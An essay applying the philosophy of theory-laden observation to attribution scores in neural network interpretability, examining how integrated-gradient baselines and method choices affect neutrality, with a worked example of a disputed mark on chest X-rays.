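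In the twentieth century, philosophers called the logical empiricists hoped to base science on neutral observation reports. One of them, Carl Hempel, gave the example of an instrument's pointer lining up with a mark on a dial, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009). Anyone in the room can check that, whichever theory they believe. An attribution score seems at least as good an observation, since anyone with the network can recompute it and get the same number.

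### How theory enters an observation

Philosophers call an observation theory-laden if it depends on theory. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher, described a physicist who watches a spot of light move along a ruler and says he is measuring the electrical resistance of a coil. A visitor who knows no physics can see the same spot but can't make the same report.

Norwood Russell Hanson went further in 1958. He imagined the astronomers Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler watching the dawn together. Tycho, who believes the sun circles the earth, sees the sun rise, while Kepler sees the earth turn until the sun comes into view. In 1962 Thomas Kuhn compared a scientific revolution to the switch between seeing a duck and seeing a rabbit in the same drawing.

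These examples support three different claims:

- Perception: what people expect influences what they see.
- Meaning: a theory determines what the words in a report mean.
- Instruments: a reading is evidence only if certain assumptions about the instrument are true.

Observers' expectations sometimes affect what they perceive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a laboratory where assistants watched a screen for faint flashes, which were supposed to show that elements such as silicon were giving off particles. They reported flashes, but Ernest Rutherford's assistants saw none in similar experiments. Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick visited the laboratory and, without telling its assistants, switched the equipment back and forth between its normal setting and one in which no particles could reach the screen. The assistants reported flashes at nearly the same rate in both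 settings.

Even so, a few such cases don't show that scientists with different theories always see different things. *The Terminal Obsession* (2025), a chapter in defence of empiricism, argues that Hanson confused what happens in the eye with what happens in the mind. It also argues that switching between seeing a duck and seeing a rabbit is unlike choosing between theories in the respects that bear on whether the choice is rational.

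### Which claims apply to a computed number

The perception claim doesn't apply to computing a score, because a program that computes IG for the worked function returns the same scores whatever its user hopes to find. Expectations matter when people look at a saliency map and decide that the bright area is a lesion. Researchers could adapt Chadwick's method by mixing maps from trained and randomized networks and asking doctors to mark the lesions. If the doctors marked lesions equally often in both, their readings would not be evidence about the trained network.

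Expectations can also affect which numbers a researcher reports. When Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron, he wrote "Publish" beside the data for one oil drop. After he calculated a charge from those data that differed from his other results, he wrote "Won't work" and left them out without explanation. Someone who computes IG from six baselines and shows only the map that makes sense has done something similar, even if all six computations were correct.

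The meaning claim applies to the words people use to describe a score. "IG from (0, 0) gives x1 a score of 1" uses only defined terms, but "The feature x1 contributed 1 to the output" depends on what a contribution is, and each attribution method is in effect a different proposed definition of contribution.

Attribution scores also depend on assumptions about the instrument that produces them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a thermometer, whose reading someone can challenge by denying that such a thermometer, used in this way, indicates the patient's temperature. A saliency map is closer to a functional brain scan. Programs estimate the oxygen in the blood from radio signals, estimate the activity of neurons from the oxygen, and turn the result into colours, so the accuracy of the picture depends on the assumptions behind each estimate.

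The assumptions behind IG include that the program takes enough steps and that the baseline represents the absence of the features. Users can check whether there are enough steps by adding up the scores, but they have no similar check for the baseline because no other instrument measures absence.

### The argument against neutrality

An argument that attribution scores aren't neutral could run as follows:

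1. An observation is neutral between rival hypotheses only if people can fix its content without assuming any of them.
2. An attribution score depends on a method and a baseline.
3. Neither the model nor the data settles which method and baseline to use.
4. Some choices favour one of the rivals.
5. So the score isn't neutral between them.

The argument depends on the weak definition of neutrality given here. If neutral observations had to be free of all theory, even a thermometer reading would not qualify, and the argument would not be specific to attribution. Under the weak definition, a thermometer reading can be neutral between two explanations of a fever but not between two theories of how mercury expands. An attribution score can likewise be neutral in one dispute but not in another, so the argument has to be made separately for each pair of rivals.

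It is well established that attribution scores depend on the method and baseline, with small exceptions such as the gradient, which has no baseline. Even the gradient depends on the input's units. Measuring a length in centimetres instead of metres makes its gradient a hundredth as large.

It is also true that the model and the data leave the choice of baseline open, but this is a weaker objection than it sounds, because a precise question can settle the baseline for everyone who asks it. People asking the same question can reasonably disagree about the baseline only when the question is vague or several baselines fit it.

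In one sense, a choice favours a hypothesis over its rival if it leads to a score that supports that hypothesis. IG from (0, 0) suggests that the worked function relies mainly on x1, while IG from (1.5, 0) suggests that it relies only on x2. A score can still be neutral when the choice behind it favours a hypothesis in this sense. Similarly, an astronomer sees moons around Jupiter but not around Venus, and both observations are neutral because aiming the telescope requires no assumptions about moons.

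In a stronger sense, a choice favours a hypothesis if the reason for making it is good only when that hypothesis is true. Suppose one researcher thinks that a network recognises melanoma by its dark colour, and another thinks that it uses the outline. The second researcher computes IG from a black baseline, and the dark pixels get scores near zero. The second researcher chose black to represent the absence of information, but if the network recognises melanoma by its dark colour, black is the most informative colour in the picture. The first researcher can reasonably reject the baseline, because accepting it would mean giving up the hypothesis before testing it.

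The argument therefore succeeds when someone reads a score as a measure of importance and can defend the baseline only by assuming that one of the rivals is correct. It doesn't establish that every score depends on one side's assumptions in every dispute.

### Scores and frames of reference

One reply is that attribution scores seem to conflict only when people leave out the method and baseline. A passenger who walks forward at 1 metre per second on a train moving at 30 has a velocity of 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. Both velocities are objective, and they are compatible because each is relative to a different reference frame. Similarly, a score stated with its method and baseline is a reproducible fact, and a different score from another baseline doesn't contradict it.

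The reply is right about reproducibility, but frames of reference also come with a conversion rule. At everyday speeds it is

velocity in the new frame = velocity in the old frame − velocity of the new frame

The velocity of the new frame is measured in the old one. The rule works for a passenger, a bird or a ball, and someone who uses it doesn't have to know anything else about the moving object.

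For linear functions, IG has a similar rule. The score from the old baseline x′ is the weight times the distance from that baseline, so the score from a new baseline x″ is

new score = old score × (xᵢ − x″ᵢ) / (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)

This works as long as the feature's value differs from the old baseline. For nonlinear functions no such rule exists, as a comparison of two functions at (2, 1) shows:

| Function | IG from (0, 0) | IG from (1.5, 0) |
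|---|---|---|
| min(x1, 1) + 0.3·x2 | (1, 0.3) | (0, 0.3) |
| 0.5·x1 + 0.3·x2 | (1, 0.3) | (0.25, 0.3) |

A conversion rule would start from the same input, baselines and scores in both rows, so it would give the same answer for both functions. But the correct answers are different, so anyone who wants the second set of scores has to compute them from the function.

Readers can convert a velocity from one frame of reference to another, but they can't convert an attribution score from one baseline to another without running the network. This is only an inconvenience if everyone in a dispute has access to the network, because they can recompute the scores from a baseline they consider more suitable. It is a more serious limitation when a company publishes scores for a model that outsiders can't run.

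Physicists can also rely on quantities that are the same in every frame, such as the difference between two everyday velocities. Similarly, when features don't interact, the difference between a feature's scores on two inputs is the same for every baseline, because changing the baseline shifts both scores by the same amount. When features interact, this difference can depend on the baseline. For the function x1·x2, moving from (1, 1) to (2, 1) raises the IG score of x1 by 0.5 if the baseline is (0, 0) and by 1 if it is (0, 1).

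By the dummy axiom, a feature that the function ignores gets an IG score of zero from any baseline. Apart from numerical error, a nonzero score therefore proves that the function depends on that feature somewhere between the baseline and the input, and this holds even if one objects to the choice of baseline. A zero score does not prove that the function ignores the feature, since x1 scores zero from (1.5, 0) although the function depends on it.

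### Assumptions that neither side disputes

An observation can depend on theory without depending on the theory it is used to test, as Peter Kosso argues in *Observation* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998). If a theory determined both the evidence used to test it and the meaning of that evidence, it would seem guaranteed to pass, yet scientists often make observations that count against their theories. Kosso suggests that independence between the theory behind an observation and the theory under test can avoid this circularity and perhaps restore objectivity.

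Ian Hacking argued that people see with a microscope rather than through it, because using one is more like handling a tool than looking through a window. A biologist who uses a microscope relies on optical theory, but that theory contains no claims about how cells divide.

Much of the theory behind an attribution score is neutral between rival explanations of how a network makes its predictions. For example, the chain rule and the sum over steps in integrated gradients (IG) have nothing to do with whether a network recognises melanoma by colour or by outline. To find the assumptions that aren't neutral, researchers can write down what must be true for the method or baseline to be suitable, then check whether any of the rival explanations is inconsistent with it.

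| Rival hypotheses | Choice | What the choice assumes | Does a rival deny it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network recognises melanoma by its dark colour, or by its outline | IG from a black image | Black tells the network nothing | Yes, the hypothesis about colour |
| The network detects warming since the nineteenth century mainly in the Himalayas, or mainly in the tropics | IG from the average of 1850–1880 | The average fairly represents the earlier climate | No |
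| An attention head matters but is saturated, or it plays no part | Attribution patching | The output changes in a straight line as the activation changes | Yes, the hypothesis about saturation |

Researchers can also use the check to find ways to repair a biased test. In the melanoma dispute, if both researchers want to know why the network chose melanoma over healthy skin, they might accept a picture of healthy skin as the baseline. In the dispute about the attention head, they can use exact patching, which doesn't rely on a linear approximation. Exact patching showed how much attribution patching had underestimated head L4H11 in GPT-2 Small.

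Exact patching still needs a replacement activation, and the rivals may disagree about which one to use. If one of them thinks the head encodes the prompt's language, that rival may object that a replacement from another prompt in the same language leaves this information in place. Passing the check for one assumption therefore narrows the dispute to the remaining assumptions, but it doesn't make the score neutral in every respect.

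### When agreement counts as evidence

The philosopher William Wimsatt called a result robust if several independent ways of detecting it agree. Ian Hacking gave the example of small dense bodies in blood platelets, which appear under both an electron microscope and a fluorescence microscope. The two instruments use different physical processes, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if both produced the same false image.

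The strength of this argument depends on how independent the methods are. If three methods are each wrong in one case out of ten and their errors are unrelated, all three are wrong in one case out of a thousand. If they all have the same fault, they are all wrong in the same one case out of ten, and the second and third methods add no evidence.

Attribution methods often share the same fault. For the worked function, the gradient, gradient×input and attribution patching all give x1 a score of zero, even though removing x1 would change the output. All three scores come from one gradient on the flat part of the function, so their agreement is not independent evidence that removing x1 would make no difference.

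In other cases, two methods agree because they are nearly the same method. Sarpong and Commey list several such pairs. DeepLIFT, with one of its propagation rules, approaches IG as the differences between input and baseline get smaller, and a version of layer-wise relevance propagation reduces to gradient×input on ReLU networks without added constants. Sarpong and Commey point out that people can't discover these equivalences by comparing heatmaps. Readers may therefore take two matching maps as independent confirmation of a result, even though the two methods did nearly the same calculation.

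Agreement between a gradient method and exact patching is better evidence than agreement between two gradient methods, because exact patching uses no gradients and so can't fail through saturation in the same way. But if both methods use the same replacement activation, their agreement isn't evidence that the activation was a good choice, since agreement is evidence only against errors the methods don't share.

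Researchers who disagree about the baseline should therefore report how the scores change with it. For the worked function at (2, 1), let the baseline be (b, 0). The IG score of x1 is 1 − b until b reaches 1 and zero after that, while the score of x2 is always 0.3. So x1 ranks first if b is below 0.7, and x2 ranks first if b is above 0.7. Both sides can accept this result, since it doesn't favour any value of b. If both sides consider only values of b below 0.7 reasonable, they also agree that x1 ranks first. If not, they know which values of b they still have to argue about.

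### What writers on interpretability say

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) say that observations of neural networks are exact and experiments perfectly reproducible, unlike those in other sciences, but that all observations are theory-laden. Both claims can be true because the numbers can be exact while their interpretation depends on theory. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that researchers who hold different theories can accept the same data and the same statistical tests and still disagree about the interpretation.

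The main example is the sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a network's activations as combinations of a few simpler concepts. Anyone who uses one is committed to the theory that the network represents concepts as quantities that add up, with only a few active at a time. Its output would therefore not be neutral in a dispute about whether a network represents concepts in this way. The results can still look free of theory, because the tool learns the concepts without anyone labelling them.

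Ayonrinde and Jaburi think some interpretations are better than others. They believe that a trained network contains an explanation of its own behaviour, and they call a researcher's explanation faithful to the extent that the activations it predicts at each layer match the real ones. This standard doesn't require a baseline. However, a list of attribution scores doesn't predict activations, so researchers can't use the standard to choose between IG's (1/3, 2/3) and the Shapley value's (1/2, 1/2) for x1·x2². The standard also requires a measure of how closely activations match, and they accept that the choice of measure depends on the researcher's goals.

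Mel Andrews's 2023 paper *The Devil in the Data* criticises the hope that data can speak for themselves if there are enough of them. Andrews argues that theory shapes science from the start, including the choice of what to measure. In attribution, researchers must choose the features before computing any scores, such as whether to score pixels or regions, and words or parts of words. Two researchers who choose differently don't yet have scores they can compare.

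Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, think it is too simple to say that machine learning is either full of theory or free of it. By theory they mean knowledge of the field where scientists apply a model, such as biology or physics, and they distinguish three ways in which it can be involved:

- Theory-indifference: someone can carry out a step in building a model without using any theory of the field. Training is an example, because engineers can use the same procedure to predict cancer risk or income.
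- Theory-infection: theory gets into the model through the data, for instance because biologists have sorted a database into categories that reflect their theories.
- Theory-aid: scientists use their theories to interpret a finished model.

Termine and colleagues illustrate theory-aid with a classifier that separates cancer-causing mutations from harmless ones. Its creators compared its results with a standard vocabulary of biological processes and found that terms such as "growth" scored high for the cancer-causing mutations, which made sense to biologists. Termine and colleagues say such comparisons help biologists see a model's relevance to their work but don't ensure that the model is reliable. Likewise, a saliency map that matches a doctor's expectations doesn't ensure that the model is reliable.

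Termine and colleagues write about models, not attribution scores, but their distinctions also apply to scores. The formula for integrated gradients is the same in every field, but choosing the years 1850–1880 as a baseline takes some knowledge of climate. This kind of theory rarely threatens neutrality, because two people who disagree about a network usually agree about the history of the climate. Theories about the network itself do threaten neutrality, but Termine and colleagues don't discuss them.

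*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) defends methods that explain a model after training, including attribution. Scientists have always learned from simplified models that are partly false, so Oh argues that an explanation can be useful without matching the network perfectly, as long as researchers state its limits and test the ideas they draw from it. Oh calls this bounded factivity.

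Oh's evidence is a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues, who trained networks on images of pancreatic tissue. They used existing theory to choose the six markers for staining the tissue, so the observations were theory-laden from the start. Diabetes research usually concentrates on the beta cells, which make insulin, but the best model focused on two other kinds of cell and on nerve structures. The attribution maps also led Klein and colleagues to suspect that the clusters of hormone-producing cells lie closer to fat cells in people with diabetes. They measured the distances and confirmed this statistically, adjusting for age, sex and body mass index.

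The study supports Kosso's point, since theory guided the choice of markers but didn't determine the result. It is weaker evidence that attribution scores are good observations of a network. The distances between cells are facts about tissue, and they would be the same even if the maps had completely misrepresented the network. A lucky guess could have led to the same measurements. The defence, as Oh acknowledges, relies mainly on this one study and gives no measurable criterion for how far an explanation may depart from the model.

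Sarpong and Commey's position is the closest to the argument against neutrality. They say that which of two attribution methods is correct usually depends on which axioms one prefers, and that stating the axioms turns an unresolvable dispute about evidence into a modelling decision. This is true of the two ways to divide the credit for x1·x2², but not when people want to predict the result of an intervention, since running the network gives the same answer whichever axioms they prefer.

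### A dispute about a mark on an X-ray

Suppose a network is trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. One hospital prints a small mark on its images, and many of its patients in the training data had pneumonia. An auditor thinks the network relies on the mark, while a developer thinks it relies on shadows in the lungs.

Suppose for simplicity that the network's output is min(m + s, 1), where m is 1 if the mark is present and 0 if it isn't, and s is defined the same way for a shadow. Shrikumar and colleagues used this function to illustrate saturation. The image in dispute has both the mark and a shadow, so the output is 1.

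The developer computes the gradient for the mark and gets 0. IG with the same image minus the mark as the baseline also gives the mark a score of 0, because the output is 1 all along the line. The auditor computes IG from a baseline image with neither the mark nor a shadow. The output rises during the first half of the line and then stays level, so the mark and the shadow get 0.5 each.

| Report | Can both sides accept it? |
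|---|---|
| The gradient for the mark is 0 at this image | Yes |
| IG from the same image without the mark gives the mark 0 | Yes |
| IG from an image with neither gives the mark 0.5 | Yes |
| The output depends on the mark somewhere between those last two images | Yes, it follows from the score of 0.5 |
| The mark played no part in the diagnosis | No |
| The mark was responsible for half of the diagnosis | No |

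The last two images are the one with neither feature and the one in dispute. One side rejects a report when it interprets a score as the mark's true share of the diagnosis. The developer can reject the claim that the mark accounts for half of the diagnosis, because that figure depends on comparing the image with one that also lacks the shadow. The shadow may be hiding the mark's effect, so the auditor can reject the claim that the mark played no part.

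*The Terminal Obsession* recommends handling such disputes by "winding back", which means returning to an earlier stage of the process that produced the evidence and describing it without the disputed term. The chapter's historical example is the choice between Einstein's special theory of relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the ether. Einstein could describe the experiments that favoured his theory without terms that would prejudice the choice. Removing all theoretical terms at once is probably impossible, but it is enough to remove the disputed ones.

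Here the disputed terms are "relies on" and "contribution". Winding back from the scores leads to the outputs of the network:

| | Shadow | No shadow |
|---|---|---|
| Mark | 1 | 1 |
| No mark | 1 | 0 |

Both sides can accept these four numbers without accepting a baseline or an attribution method. The numbers show that the developer was right about this patient, since the diagnosis would have been the same without the mark. The auditor was also right to worry, because the network diagnoses pneumonia in a patient with clear lungs if the image carries the mark. The developer used "relies on" to mean that the network needs the mark for this diagnosis, while the auditor used it to mean that the mark is enough to produce a pneumonia diagnosis.

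The auditor and the developer could still disagree about whether the mark deserves half the credit for the original diagnosis. Running the network again won't settle that, because they already agree about every output. But they don't need to settle it to decide whether the hospital can use the network safely.

A real X-ray has thousands of pixels instead of two features, and someone has to decide what to put in place of the mark. The same method applies. The researchers can report that they set the pixels in a certain rectangle to a certain grey, and what the output was, instead of reporting that they removed the mark. If black pixels give a different output from grey ones, they should report both. Researchers may then still disagree about which of the two pictures really lacks the mark. The best way to avoid that is to find patients who had one X-ray with the mark and another without it,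 taken at around the same time. Nobody then has to choose a fill, although the researchers still have to make sure that the two X-rays don't differ in some other way that affects the network's output.
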